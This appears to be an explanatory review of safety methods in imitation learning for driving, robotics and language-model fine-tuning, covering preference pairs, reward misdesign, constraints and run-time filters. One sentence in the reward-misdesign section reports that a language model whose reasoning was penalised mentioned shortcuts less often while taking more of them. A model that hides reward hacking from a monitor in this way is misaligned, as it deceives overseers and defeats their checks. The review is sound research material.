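NC measures whether a plan avoids at-fault collisions, and DAC measures whether it stays within the drivable area. EP measures progress, TTC measures whether the plan keeps enough time before a possible collision, and C measures comfort. Each score ranges from 0 to 1, though papers usually multiply by 100. A plan that scores zero on NC or DAC scores zero overall. Human drivers average 94.8 and lose almost all of the remaining points on progress.

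#### The mixed target

The planner first learns from a target that combines the human's path with the PDM score. With $d_i$ for candidate $i$'s distance from the human's trajectory, and the weights that Shang and colleagues chose, the target works out as

$$p_i \propto \text{PDMS}_i \times e^{-0.1\,d_i}$$

In the emergency-braking example, similarity alone gave equal probability to stopping short and to hitting the car in front, while the mixed target gives the crash zero probability. The score also outweighs similarity in the mixture. For example, a candidate with a perfect score at distance 5 gets slightly more probability than one that follows the human exactly and scores 0.6.

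#### Choosing the pairs

After 30 passes through the data, the planner trains for ten more with preference pairs added. For each scene, the software draws 1,024 trajectories from the current policy. The preferred trajectory is the one rated highest under the mixed target. The rejected trajectory is the one closest to the human's among those with a PDM score below 0.3. Shang and colleagues chose this rule because they found that pairs using the lowest-rated trajectory were too simple to teach the planner much. An alternative rule rejects the unsafe trajectory closest to the preferred one. The mixed-target loss still applies during these ten passes, along with a penalty for drifting from the earlier policy.

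These are the results on the test scenes, where higher is better in every column.

| Training | At-fault collisions | Staying on the road | Progress | Time to collision | PDM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 97.6 | 91.2 | 77.5 | 92.9 | 82.5 |
| PDM score only | 95.3 | 97.3 | 85.9 | 88.7 | 87.2 |
| Both | 97.9 | 97.3 | 84.0 | 93.6 | 88.8 |
| Both, then pairs with the lowest-rated rejected | 98.4 | 97.5 | 83.5 | 94.6 | 89.3 |
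| Both, then pairs with unsafe paths near the preferred one | 98.1 | 98.2 | 84.3 | 94.2 | 89.7 |
| Both, then pairs with unsafe paths near the human's | 98.5 | 98.1 | 84.3 | 94.8 | 90.0 |

The full method beats imitation by 7.5 points. Putting the simulator's score into the target accounts for 6.3 of those points, and preference training adds the other 1.2. Preference training with the simple pairs already adds 0.5, so rejecting near-human failures adds about 0.7 here. Even the 1.2 may overstate the effect of preference training, since the ablation has no version that trained for ten more passes without pairs.

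The planner trained on the PDM score alone stayed on the road far better than the imitator but lost 4.7 points on at-fault collisions, against 2.4 for the imitator, even though only its training penalised such collisions. Shang and colleagues attribute this to aggressive driving that ignores human intent, which fits the planner's high score for progress. Another possible reason is that a planner never learns the scores perfectly. A path that just clears a parked car can score as well as one with room to spare, so a small mistake about the scene can cause a crash. Human drivers tend to leave room, and a planner that also imitates them learns some of that margin without anyone having to define it.

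### Pushing a path away from a nearby failure

DPO needs a policy that assigns a probability to each candidate. Many planners output a path directly, and their training can instead penalise paths that are close to a known failure. *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called NegWAM. It retrains a world-action model, which is a network that predicts both the upcoming video and the car's path.

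They could not get failures by sampling from the model, because eight plans for the same scene differed by only 0.02 m on average. Instead, they searched a fixed list of about 16,000 trajectories and kept those that were on average between 0.3 and 1 m from the expert's path and scored zero on an extended version of the PDM score. The list contained at least one such trajectory for 85.8% of the training samples. Not all of these are crashes, since the extended score is also zero for driving in the wrong direction or running a red light, but the figure suggests that a small gap between a good path and a bad one is common.

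Let $e$ be the distance between such a failure and the expert's path, and $d$ the distance between the failure and the planner's path. The repelling term is

$$\max(0,\; 0.9\,e - d)$$

Suppose the failure lies 0.8 m to the right of the expert's path. A planner that drifts 0.2 m to the right is 0.6 m from the failure, inside the 0.72 m margin, so its penalty is $0.72 - 0.6 = 0.12$. A planner that drifts 0.2 m to the left has the same matching loss but is 1 m from the failure, so its penalty is zero. The penalty is also zero on the expert's path, so the term never opposes a perfect copy. A fixed margin of 1 m would have pushed the planner off the expert's path.

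A second term, the ranking term, trains the network to rate the expert's path above the failures for the same scene. On a set of difficult scenes, the original model scored 37.7 on the extended score, and a version that only trained for longer scored 38.2. Adding the repelling term gave 39.1, adding the ranking term gave 38.8, and adding both gave 40.4. Zhang and colleagues had no separate validation scenes and published their tuning results on these same test scenes. Other settings scored between 39.0 and 39.8, so 40.4 is probably a little too high, but every setting beat the version that only trained for longer.

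#### Generating the failures

A fixed list covers only the mistakes on it. BeyondDrive, the method in *Beyond Imitation* (2026), trains a generator to produce new, unsafe trajectories close to the expert's, and samples them so that they don't all fail in the same way. Its loss pulls the planner's path towards the expert's and pushes it away from the generated failures. With the Latent TransFuser planner, it reached a PDM score of 89.7. Shang and colleagues list a score of 83.8 for the same planner trained by imitation.

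Zhang and colleagues applied all of BeyondDrive, including its original failures, to their own model, where it scored 38.8 on the difficult scenes, only 0.6 points above the version that trained for longer. This does not contradict the original result, because the model and scenes were different and the group that re-ran it had a competing method. Together, the two results suggest that the size of the benefit depends heavily on how good the planner already is.

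### Using close calls that really happened

*SafeAlign-VLA* (Tian, Lian and colleagues, 2026) takes its unsafe examples from recordings of human driving. It counts a drive as unsafe if the time to collision falls below two seconds at any point in the next four seconds. For each unsafe drive, the software proposes alternatives that stay in the lane but accelerate or brake differently, and the one with the best PDM score becomes the safe target.

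Their vision-language-action model first learns to correct mistakes. Its prompt contains the unsafe path with an explanation of what is wrong, and the target is the safe alternative. In a reinforcement-learning stage, the model then proposes several paths, and the software compares each path's reward with the average of the group. Training pulls paths with above-average rewards towards the safe alternative. A path with a below-average reward pays a penalty if it comes within a fixed margin $m$ of the unsafe drive:

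$$|\hat A| \, \max(0,\; m - d)$$

where $|\hat A|$ is how far the reward falls below average, in standard deviations. A worse path therefore gets a harder push, unlike in DPO, where the order alone counts.

| Training | At-fault collisions | Time to collision | PDM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation | 98.2 | 95.2 | 87.8 |
| With unsafe drives separated and corrected | 98.8 | 98.4 | 88.3 |
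| Then ordinary reinforcement learning | 98.4 | 96.1 | 88.5 |
| With the safe and unsafe paths as reference points | 98.5 | 97.8 | 88.9 |
| With self-correction during training as well | 98.6 | 98.1 | 89.1 |

Most of the improvement in time to collision came when the model stopped imitating drives with close calls, before any repelling term was added. Ordinary reinforcement learning then reversed much of that improvement, and the reference points restored most of what was lost. The experiment does not separate the effect of pulling the model towards the safe path from the effect of pushing it away from the unsafe one.

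On DeepAccident, a set of simulated crash scenarios, the model's planned paths collided in 3.36% of cases, compared with 5.13% for the best of five general vision-language models. Tian and colleagues did not repeat the ablation there, so the unsafe examples may account for only part of the difference.

*CARF* (2026) applies the same idea to robots that handle objects, pulling their behavior toward successes and pushing it away from failures. It warns against reusing the parts of a failed attempt that look most like a success, since these may contain the mistake that caused the failure.

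### When only whole runs carry a label

All of these driving methods rely on knowing which path is unsafe in which scene. Sometimes people know only that a whole run went badly, as with an accident report or a chatbot conversation that a user has flagged. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) starts from 50 runs marked unsafe and 200 unmarked runs, some safe and some not. No step has a label, and there is no simulator.

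SafeMIL first learns a cost for each pair of situation and action. It draws a bag of $K$ marked runs and a bag of $K$ unmarked ones, and trains the cost so that the marked bag has the higher total, using the same choice model as DPO. Comparing single runs would often mislead it, because an unmarked run may be just as bad. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the unmarked runs are safe, the chance that an unmarked bag contains at least one safe run is

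$$1 - (1-\alpha)^K$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, this is 20% for one run and 97% for sixteen. The policy then learns by behaviour cloning on the unmarked runs, each with a weight that falls exponentially with its estimated cost.

SafeMIL trains the policy to copy unsafe runs less, but its loss has no term that pushes the policy away from dangerous actions, even those that appear in no good run. Like other methods that only reweight demonstrations, it does not distinguish dangerous errors from harmless ones.

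The tests used six simulated tasks, three with walking or swimming bodies under a speed limit and three with a small robot that had to avoid hazards. SafeMIL was safer than the other imitation methods on all three speed tasks and one navigation task, but another method did better on a second navigation task. On the swimming task, the team tested bags of 1 to 128 runs. Unsafe behaviour decreased as the bags grew, then levelled off within that range. Neither shortening the runs from ten steps to one nor weighting single steps instead of whole runs made much difference.

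The same team's next method, *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026), does act on the policy's own choices. It turns the learned cost into a cost-to-go and adds it to the cloning loss, much as TD3+BC adds a value. On one navigation task, performance worsened steadily as the number of marked runs fell from 50 to 5, because fewer runs covered fewer kinds of unsafe behaviour. Removing a term that gives neighbouring steps of a run similar internal representations also raised costs across the six tasks.

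### Who decides what is unsafe

Pairs and repelling terms transfer someone's judgement of safety into the policy, so they can be no better than that judgement. In the driving methods, the judgement comes mostly from a formula. Tian and colleagues' two-second rule marked about 35,000 of NAVSIM's 103,000 training drives as unsafe, while NAVSIM's own rule gives human drivers full marks for time to collision on its test scenes. Both rules are reasonable, but a planner trained with the two-second rule would learn to avoid about a third of normal driving, which is quite different from learning to avoid crashes.

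DriveDPO's threshold of 0.3 is lenient. Under the formula, a path that stays on the road, hits nothing and gets full marks for time to collision scores at least 0.42, so it can never be the rejected path. A near miss usually scores above the threshold too. For example, one with zero for time to collision, 0.8 for progress and full marks for comfort scores $(4 + 0 + 2)/12 = 0.5$. The rejected paths are therefore mainly those that crash or leave the road.

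Within that group, the labels do not distinguish degrees of harm, just as the matching loss did not distinguish one wrong action from another. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a score of zero covers violations of different kinds and severity. If every available path ends in a collision, a scrape along a barrier and a head-on crash can both score zero, so the labels do not train the learner to choose the scrape.

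Mixing a simulator's score into the training target can weaken the protection that copying gives against dangers the simulator does not score. Suppose the human driver swings wide of a parked van in case someone steps out, and in the recording nobody does. A candidate path that passes close to the van, at distance 5 from the human's path, gets the same PDM score. A target based on similarity alone would give this candidate 0.7% of the probability of the human's path, since $e^{-5} \approx 0.007$. DriveDPO's mixed target gives it $e^{-0.5}$, or 61%. If the closer pass is also a little quicker, it may score higher than the human's path. Shang and colleagues accept that a predefined formula cannot capture every risk, and suggest mining preferences from recorded drives instead.

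There is some evidence that what a planner learns from scored failures carries over to other hazards. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, someone opens the door of a parked car. The original model plans to pass close by, and the retrained model plans a wider path around it. But in another example, the expert overtakes a stopped car, the original model slows down behind it, and the retrained model drives straight into it.

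### Does a better score mean a safer car?

All four driving methods use a version of the PDM score, or a part of it, to label paths or choose targets, and then report the PDM score on new scenes. The results show that the planners have learned what the score rewards. Safety is a narrower question, and the evidence from the individual parts of the score is mixed. The table compares each method with its starting point on ordinary test scenes. NegWAM and BeyondDrive use the extended score, and the BeyondDrive figures are from Zhang and colleagues' re-run.

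| | Overall score | At-fault collisions | Staying on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveDPO, preference stage | 88.8 → 90.0 | 97.9 → 98.5 | 97.3 → 98.1 |
| SafeAlign-VLA | 87.8 → 89.1 | 98.2 → 98.6 | 97.0 → 97.2 |
| NegWAM | 92.2 → 93.3 | 98.4 → 98.1 | 96.7 → 98.4 |
| BeyondDrive | 92.2 → 92.9 | 98.4 → 98.2 | 96.7 → 97.7 |

Every method improved at staying on the road. Two also had fewer at-fault collisions and two had slightly more, though changes this small could be noise. One explanation is that a road's edge doesn't move, so a path's shape is enough to show that it crosses the edge. Whether a path hits another car depends on timing and relative speed, and Zhang and colleagues point out that their distance measure captures neither.

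The overall score can also rise while safety falls. *Driving on Registers* (2026) lists two systems that, when scored on the best of several attempts, reach 94.9, just above the human drivers' 94.8. Both made more progress than the humans but did worse on collisions and on staying on the road. One scored 96.5 for staying on the road, compared with 100 for the humans. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) reports that recent planners still have a substantial number of catastrophic failures even as their benchmark results improve.

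Closed-loop tests are a better check because the planner's decisions affect the situations it faces next. On Bench2Drive's 220 short routes, DriveDPO completed 30.6% without a violation, compared with 30.0% for another planner, TCP, a difference of one or two routes. Shang and colleagues did not test DriveDPO without preference training there, so it is unknown how much the preference pairs contributed.

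Zhang and colleagues tested NegWAM in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator not used in its training. The overall score, which combines progress with safety and comfort, rose from 27.2 to 30.6. All of the gain came from the easy scenarios, where the score rose from 64.0 to 81.7. It fell from 16.1 to 15.8 on the medium scenarios, from 16.1 to 14.2 on the hard, and from 12.6 to 10.8 on the extreme.

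## Badly chosen rewards, penalty weights and hard constraints

An explicit term for danger helps only if it describes the danger correctly. Engineers can leave a danger out, measure a proxy instead, or give the danger the wrong weight.

If a reward leaves out a danger, two actions that differ only in that danger get the same score, as they would under a matching loss. The BC-SAC reward, for example, had no term for lanes. Adding the missing term fixes this, but someone has to notice the omission first.

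A stand-in usually accompanies good driving but is not the actual goal. A penalty for changing lanes discourages reckless weaving, but it also discourages moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room. Adjusting the weight does not solve the problem, since a heavier penalty makes the car less likely to move over and a lighter one permits more weaving. Even a detailed score can be a poor stand-in. The DriveDPO planner trained on the simulator's score alone had more at-fault collisions than the one trained by imitation. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), says that a penalty accidentally applied to a language model's written reasoning cut its mentions of shortcuts by 61% in a small training run, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%.

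### Too small a penalty, and too large

A reward can measure the right outcomes and still weigh them badly. Suppose a trip is 10 km long and earns 1 point per kilometre. A crash costs $P$ points and ends the trip halfway. A completed trip then scores 10, a crashed one scores $5 - P$, and staying parked scores 0. If the car crashes on a fraction $p$ of its trips, its average score is

$$10(1-p) + p(5-P) = 10 - p(5+P)$$

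| Collision penalty $P$ | Score for a crashed trip | Driving beats parking if the car crashes on fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | (always, even if every trip ends in a crash) |
| 100 | −95 | 1 trip in 10.5 |
| 100,000 | −99,995 | 1 trip in 10,000 |

Suppose a trip earns about 10 points for progress. If the crash penalty is only 3, driving into a certain collision scores better than staying parked. Raising the penalty to 100,000 means that a half-trained car that crashes on one trip in 100 averages about −990 per trip, so it learns to stay parked and gets no practice at driving. BC-SAC's loss of route progress may be a milder case of this problem.

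If a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses $P$ points per crash, driving scores higher than parking whenever the car averages more than $P$ kilometres per crash. The penalty therefore determines how high the crash rate can be before parking scores higher.

### The rewards that researchers had been using

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied this kind of check to published work. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, ten of them in detail, and could calculate the necessary scores for nine. Seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher score to crashing halfway than to staying parked.

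Under even the strictest of the nine papers' reward functions, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American 16- or 17-year-old and still count as acceptable. Knox and colleagues roughly estimated the teenager's crash rate by multiplying the rate for the age group by 37. One of the nine papers was also about a racing video game, where real-world standards do not apply. Neither point matters much when the gap is a factor of 2,000.

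Thirteen of the 19 papers also used *reward shaping*, which adds rewards to guide the learner towards good behaviour rather than to measure results. Some rewarded the car for staying near the centre of its lane, others for overtaking, and one for steering straight at all times. Potential shaping, described earlier, is a safe way to do this because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Knox and colleagues closely examined eight of the papers that used shaping. None of the eight separated the guidance from the true reward or discussed any guarantee that the ranking would stay the same.

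All eight research groups that explained how they designed their rewards used trial and error, adjusting the reward until the car drove acceptably. A reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm, training time and roads that the designers tried.

Small penalties have a reasonable defence: a large penalty can leave a policy stuck in park early in training. Knox and colleagues reply that the penalty weight can start small and rise to its proper value as the driving improves, or that training can start from a policy that already drives fairly well. Imitation provides such a policy, which is a good reason to imitate the expert first and add the reward afterwards.

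These counts cover work published by about 2020, and later methods such as BC-SAC have more carefully defined safety terms. Still, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that driving researchers were paying too little attention to reward design. It adds that the right reward depends on the region, the weather and the type of road.

### Reward errors that do no harm

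Not every mistake in a reward hurts the learner. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, classify reward errors by their effect on policy-gradient training, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models. In the simplest case, an action's raw score changes at the rate given earlier for expected cost, with reward in place of cost:

$$\pi(a)\,\big(R(a) - \bar R\big)$$

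where $R(a)$ is the action's reward and $\bar R$ is the policy's current average reward. If the policy almost never takes an action, a wrong reward for it has little effect, because $\pi(a)$ is tiny. A wrong reward for a bad action is also usually harmless as long as it stays below the average, since training still makes that action less likely.

Some reward errors help. For example, a policy may rarely choose its one excellent action and choose a mediocre one more often. The last column shows what happens if the designer wrongly gives the mediocre action the lowest reward.

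| | Probability | True reward | Rate of change, true reward | Rate of change, mediocre action scored −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent action | 0.01 | 1 | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| Mediocre action | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.284 | −0.004 |
| Bad actions | 0.79 | −1 | −0.300 | −0.016 |

Under the true reward, the mediocre action's score grows more than 17 times as fast as the excellent one's. The policy soon takes the mediocre action nearly every time, and it improves very slowly once the average reward nears 0.8. Under the wrong reward, the policy learns to take the excellent action without stalling first. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proves that the stall can last arbitrarily long if the excellent action starts out improbable enough. The proof covers a simplified policy facing a single situation.

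A small language model had to meet two requirements in each answer. When one requirement was much easier than the other, giving half credit for each sometimes taught the model only the easier one, while rewarding only answers that met both taught it both. In other cases, half credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

An error in the reward is "harmless" here if it does not slow the growth of the true average reward, so giving a scrape and a head-on crash the same low score can count as harmless. The analysis also limits all rewards to between −1 and 1. If a fatal action is a thousand times worse than an ordinary fault, leaving out its penalty can matter even when the action is rare.

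### A price or a limit

A weighted penalty puts a price on harm. Engineers can instead set a limit and ask for the closest copy of the expert that respects it:

$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad G(\theta) \le d$$

Here $L$ is the matching loss, $G$ measures harm (such as the expected number of collisions, or how far an action lies outside a safe region), and $d$ is the most harm allowed. With this limit, the designer doesn't have to decide how many kilometres of progress would offset a crash.

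The standard way to solve such a problem uses its *Lagrangian*,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, \lambda) = L(\theta) + \lambda\,\big(G(\theta) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

This looks like a weighted penalty, but training sets the weight $\lambda$, called the multiplier. After each improvement to the policy, the software updates $\lambda$ to $\max(0,\ \lambda + \alpha(G - d))$, where $\alpha$ is a step size. The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls toward zero while the policy is below it.

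A small example shows the difference. Suppose the expert cut a corner by driving 0.5 m beyond the edge of the safe area. Let $x$ be the learner's distance beyond the edge, with a matching loss of $\tfrac12(x - 0.5)^2$ and a penalty of $\tfrac{w}{2}x^2$ whenever $x$ is positive. Setting the slope of the total to zero gives

$$(x - 0.5) + w x = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \frac{0.5}{1+w}$$

The learner stops 25 cm over the edge with a penalty weight of 1, 5 cm over with a weight of 9, and 0.5 cm over with a weight of 99. No finite weight brings it back to the edge, because the slope of the squared penalty is zero there while the matching loss still pushes the learner outwards. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, prove that in general the remaining violation equals the size of the matching loss's gradient divided by the penalty weight.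 Raising the weight also means that training needs smaller steps to stay stable. In this example, the largest stable step with a weight of 99 is a hundredth of the largest with no penalty.

With the Lagrangian, the total is $\tfrac12(x-0.5)^2 + \lambda x$, which is lowest at $x = 0.5 - \lambda$. If $\lambda$ starts at zero and $\alpha = 0.5$, the violation halves with every update and $\lambda$ approaches 0.5, the value that puts the learner exactly on the edge.

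A penalty proportional to the violation rather than its square would also stop the learner at the edge if its weight exceeded 0.5. But the engineer would need to know this threshold, and the sudden change of slope at the edge makes gradient descent jitter. If the expert had stayed inside the safe area, a perfect copy would need no correction under any of these methods.

#### Alternating between copying and correcting

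Cao and Borrelli propose *interleaved projection*, which handles imitation and safety in separate training steps. After each ordinary imitation step, software finds the safe action nearest to the network's current choice for each situation in a batch. This safe action is called the projection. Several correction steps then train the network towards these projections before the next imitation step. The number of correction steps grows slowly during training, and the most successful version recalculates the projections before each correction step.

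The first experiment used a simple control problem, in which an object had to reach a target near a boundary without crossing it. As the weight of an ordinary penalty rose from 10 to 1,000, the share of test runs that went out of bounds fell from 49% to 1%, but no weight was safe in all three training runs. With interleaving, 0% or 1% of test runs went out of bounds, depending on the number of correction steps.

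The harder test used a simulated race car. The learner imitated an expert controller that was fast but left the permitted area in 26% of its runs. Training used DAgger, so the learner's own driving determined which situations entered the data.

| Training | Runs with a violation | Lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 15.3% | 5.144 s |
| Cloning an expert whose unsafe actions a filter had corrected | 6.7% | 5.189 s |
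| Penalty, best weight (0.1) | 5.8% | 5.136 s |
| Penalty, weight 10 | 20.7% | 5.209 s |
| Lagrangian multiplier, two settings | 12.8% and 15.6% | 5.178 s and 5.201 s |
| Interleaved projection, weight 10 | 1.0% | 5.139 s |

The learner had violations in 6.7% of runs, even though the filtered expert whose labels it copied had none. A heavier penalty made the car slower and less safe. In theory the multiplier should have solved the problem, but it did little better than a fixed weight.

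Interleaving was clearly the safest method, largely because of the data it collected. When Cao and Borrelli retrained a plain cloning policy on the situations that an interleaved run had collected, it had violations in 3.6% of runs, compared with 31% for one retrained on data from a plain cloning run. The theory behind interleaving gives a different explanation, which assumes that each correction mostly changes the actions that need correcting. In the racing task, however, only 6% to 7.5% of situations needed a correction, and about nine-tenths of each correction's effect was on situations that didn't. Interleaving also has its own weight, which scales the correction steps. At weights of 1 or less, violations ranged from 8% to 16%, no better than with an ordinary penalty.

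### When the limits cannot all hold

A set of constraints may have no solution. If a pedestrian steps out 10 m ahead of a car travelling at 10 m/s, stopping in time requires braking at $v^2/2d = 5$ m/s². A limit of 3 m/s² for the passengers' comfort makes that impossible. The violation then never reaches zero, so an ordinary multiplier $\lambda$ keeps rising.

*Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya, 2026) ranks constraints that cannot all be satisfied. The method combines multipliers with squared penalties, and during training it weakens the penalty for the less important constraint relative to the penalty for the more important one. For convex problems, the solution provably satisfies the more important constraint exactly, then violates the other as little as possible, and only then copies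 the expert as closely as it can. Neural networks are not convex in their parameters, so Andrews et al. tested the method on a toy car that sometimes meets a pedestrian at a crossing.

| | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| Expert | 18% |
| Acceleration limit only | 31% |
| Acceleration limit and pedestrian safety, equal rank | 14% |
| Pedestrian safety ranked first | 0% |

With only the acceleration limit, the learner was more dangerous than its expert because it could no longer brake hard enough. When both limits ranked equally, the learner broke each of them somewhat. Ranking one limit above the other removed the collisions, at least in 2,000 simulated runs of a very simple task, but Andrews and colleagues had to know which limit mattered more. That was easy here but would be harder if two groups of road users were at risk.

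### What each approach needs

Penalties suit harms that people trade against one another, such as discomfort and delay. The optimization problem always has a solution, a slightly safer action always scores slightly better, and a near miss can be penalized too. But someone has to choose the penalty weight, and a wrong weight can produce either of the two cars in the example above.

Hard constraints suit harms that no amount of progress would justify, but they require a description of what is unsafe. A learner that sees only a parked van cannot compute that description for the pedestrian hidden behind it. A hard constraint also treats all permitted outcomes alike and all violations alike. Passing a cyclist with 1 cm to spare satisfies a ban on collisions as well as passing with 1 m does, and a scrape violates it just as a head-on crash does.

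It is also hard to measure whether a system stays within a limit on rare disasters. Road deaths are so rare that almost every batch of training data would contain none, and the multiplier would fall towards zero between them. Engineers therefore limit something more frequent, such as close passes or hard braking, which reintroduces the risks of using a proxy.

### Checking actions at run time

A limit can also apply after training. A *run-time safety filter* checks each action the policy proposes and changes only those that look unsafe. On the race track, a filter on the expert removed every violation and slowed its laps by only 0.9%. That filter relied on a model of how the car moves, but robots that work from camera images often lack such a model.

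Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, built a filter without such a model, for a robot arm that picks up objects. At each moment, software scores whether the target is in view, whether the scene resembles the demonstrations, and whether the gripper is well placed. A small network combines these into a single safety score $h$, giving more weight to visibility during the approach and to the grip near contact. Another network estimates the lowest score that lies ahead:

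$$Q(s,a) = \min\big(h(s,a),\ \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))\big)$$

where $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ is a discount factor. Taking the minimum prevents good moments from compensating for a fatal one. Ignoring the discount, scores of 0.6, 0.5, −0.2 and 0.7 add up to a healthy 1.6, but their minimum is −0.2, so the filter steps in.

The networks needed examples of failure, which Ahmed and Begum collected in a simulated copy of the workspace that took about 20 minutes to build from 100 photographs. They ran roughly 500 attempts per task, moving the objects and disturbing the robot, and about 40% of the attempts failed.

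When $Q$ is negative, the filter adjusts the proposed action in the direction that raises $Q$ fastest, up to ten times. This works only if $Q$ slopes towards safe actions, and a filter can detect danger without having such a slope. A rival filter detected unsafe states almost as well, but its score was nearly flat across 97% of the unsafe region, and it found a safe action only 7% of the time. Ahmed and Begum trained $Q$ to peak at actions from successful runs and fall away smoothly around them.

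| | Runs per condition | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a sweet, simulated | 200 | 20% | 100% |
| Moving an object to a bowl, simulated | 200 | 23% | 100% |
| Picking up a sweet, real robot | 50 | 25% | 100% |
| Moving an object to a bowl, real robot | 50 | 20% | 100% |

This is a large improvement, and the filter acted less than once per run on average. But fifty successes out of fifty are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 6% at 95% confidence. The results also hold only for objects within 5 cm and 30 degrees of their demonstrated poses. Beyond that range, the predictions became unreliable. Even within it, the filter had a false-safe rate of 0.84%. "Safe" here meant that the robot would complete its task, so the tests provide little evidence about preventing injuries.

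Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection*, point out that a poor policy limits how well a robot can perform, even with a safety filter. They improve the policy first by disturbing the expert during the demonstrations. Software calculates which disturbance would bring the robot closest to an obstacle and applies it, while recording the expert's own action as the label. The recordings then include recoveries from danger that a careful expert would otherwise never have needed. With 80 demonstrations, a simulated four-legged robot trained this way collided in about 25% of runs, less often than with plain cloning but still far too often to run without a filter. The two methods complement each other because the filter has less to correct when the policy has already learned to recover.

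## The same problem in fine-tuning language models

Supervised fine-tuning averages cross-entropy over an answer's tokens, so the loss can hide harmful errors, as a driving loss can. Suppose the reference answer to a question about paracetamol is "Adults may take up to 4 grams a day.", which is ten tokens including the full stop. Two models each give nine of these tokens a probability of 0.99 and the remaining token a lower probability.

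| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain token | "may" | "4" |
| Probability of that token | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Where the other 0.4 goes | "can" | "8" |
| Average loss | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| Effect of the alternative | The same advice | Twice the daily maximum, which can damage the liver |

Training also corrects both errors equally, lowering the raw scores of "can" and "8" by the same amount. A third model assigns a probability of 0.8 to "can" and 0.2 to "may". Its advice is correct, but its average loss is 0.170, almost three times that of model B.

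### Where the comparison with driving is weaker

Model B is unlikely in practice. Pretraining includes a great deal of text in which "may" and "can" are interchangeable and the daily maximum is almost always 4 grams, so a pretrained model puts most of its leftover probability on harmless rewording. A driving network trained from scratch, by contrast, learns about alternatives only from its recordings.

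Language also allows many more correct answers than driving does. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, point out that one demonstration can mix essential reasoning with interchangeable word choices, formatting habits and occasional mistakes. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, object that supervised fine-tuning treats a single reference answer as the only correct one. A high loss is therefore weaker evidence of bad behaviour than in driving, and much of the loss may be unrelated to safety.

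Pretraining doesn't always make the errors harmless, though. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied how harmful behaviour spreads after narrow fine-tuning. They combined three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on bad answers from one of the twelve combinations, and tested it on all twelve.

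Models trained on bad answers about one topic often gave harmful answers about others. The behaviour spread less easily between tasks, though advice and tutoring affected each other more than either affected critique. The prompt also mattered, since an open question about a risky investment leaves more room for a plausible harmful answer than a request to summarise a passage of mathematics. Training on good answers from almost any combination of topic and task brought the rate of harmful answers back to nearly zero. Errors in a pretrained model are therefore related, and the average loss on the fine-tuning data does not measure how far they spread across topics and tasks.

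### Weights on tokens

As noted earlier, giving important tokens, such as doses, more weight strengthens the pull towards the label but does not rank the alternatives. Let $w$ be the weight, $\pi$ the model's list of probabilities, and $e_y$ a list with 1 for the reference token and 0 for every other. A training step moves the raw scores in the direction

$$w\,(e_y - \pi)$$

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 to "4" and 0.2 each to "3" and "8". Three grams is a cautious answer and eight is dangerous. The last row adds a penalty equal to the probability of "8".

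| | Change for "4" | Change for "3" | Change for "8" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | +0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Weight 10 | +4.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Weight 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight 1 and a penalty on "8" | +0.52 | −0.16 | −0.36 |

The changes for "3" and "8" are equal whatever the weight, and only the penalty singles out the overdose. If the reference answer itself contained the overdose, a nonnegative weight could at best ignore it, because lowering the probability of "8" would require a negative weight. Li and colleagues prove that this limit holds for weighted cross-entropy in general. They add that the result concerns each token's direct effect, since tokens share the network's parameters and a change at one position can alter the model's behaviour at others.

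Most recent weighting methods weight tokens by the model's confidence rather than by the harm an error would cause. DFT, for example, multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model already gives it, on the theory that very surprising tokens are often noise. Li and colleagues compared several such methods with their own, SCALE, which fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way, freezes it, and then trains small added components to weaken, reverse or amplify the changes from fine-tuning. These components are trained to make the model's predictions more certain. The figures below are average scores on maths and coding benchmarks.

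| | Maths: ordinary | Maths: DFT | Maths: SCALE | Code: ordinary | Code: DFT | Code: SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.5 | 32.8 | 37.8 | 30.2 | 32.8 | 34.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.9 | 37.5 | 43.6 | 43.2 | 42.2 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 20.0 | 34.7 | 36.6 | 45.7 | 40.0 | 47.3 |

Token weights affect performance, but the rule that helped with maths made two of the three models worse at code. The SCALE scores somewhat overstate performance, because they come from the best of 42 settings, chosen on the same benchmarks.

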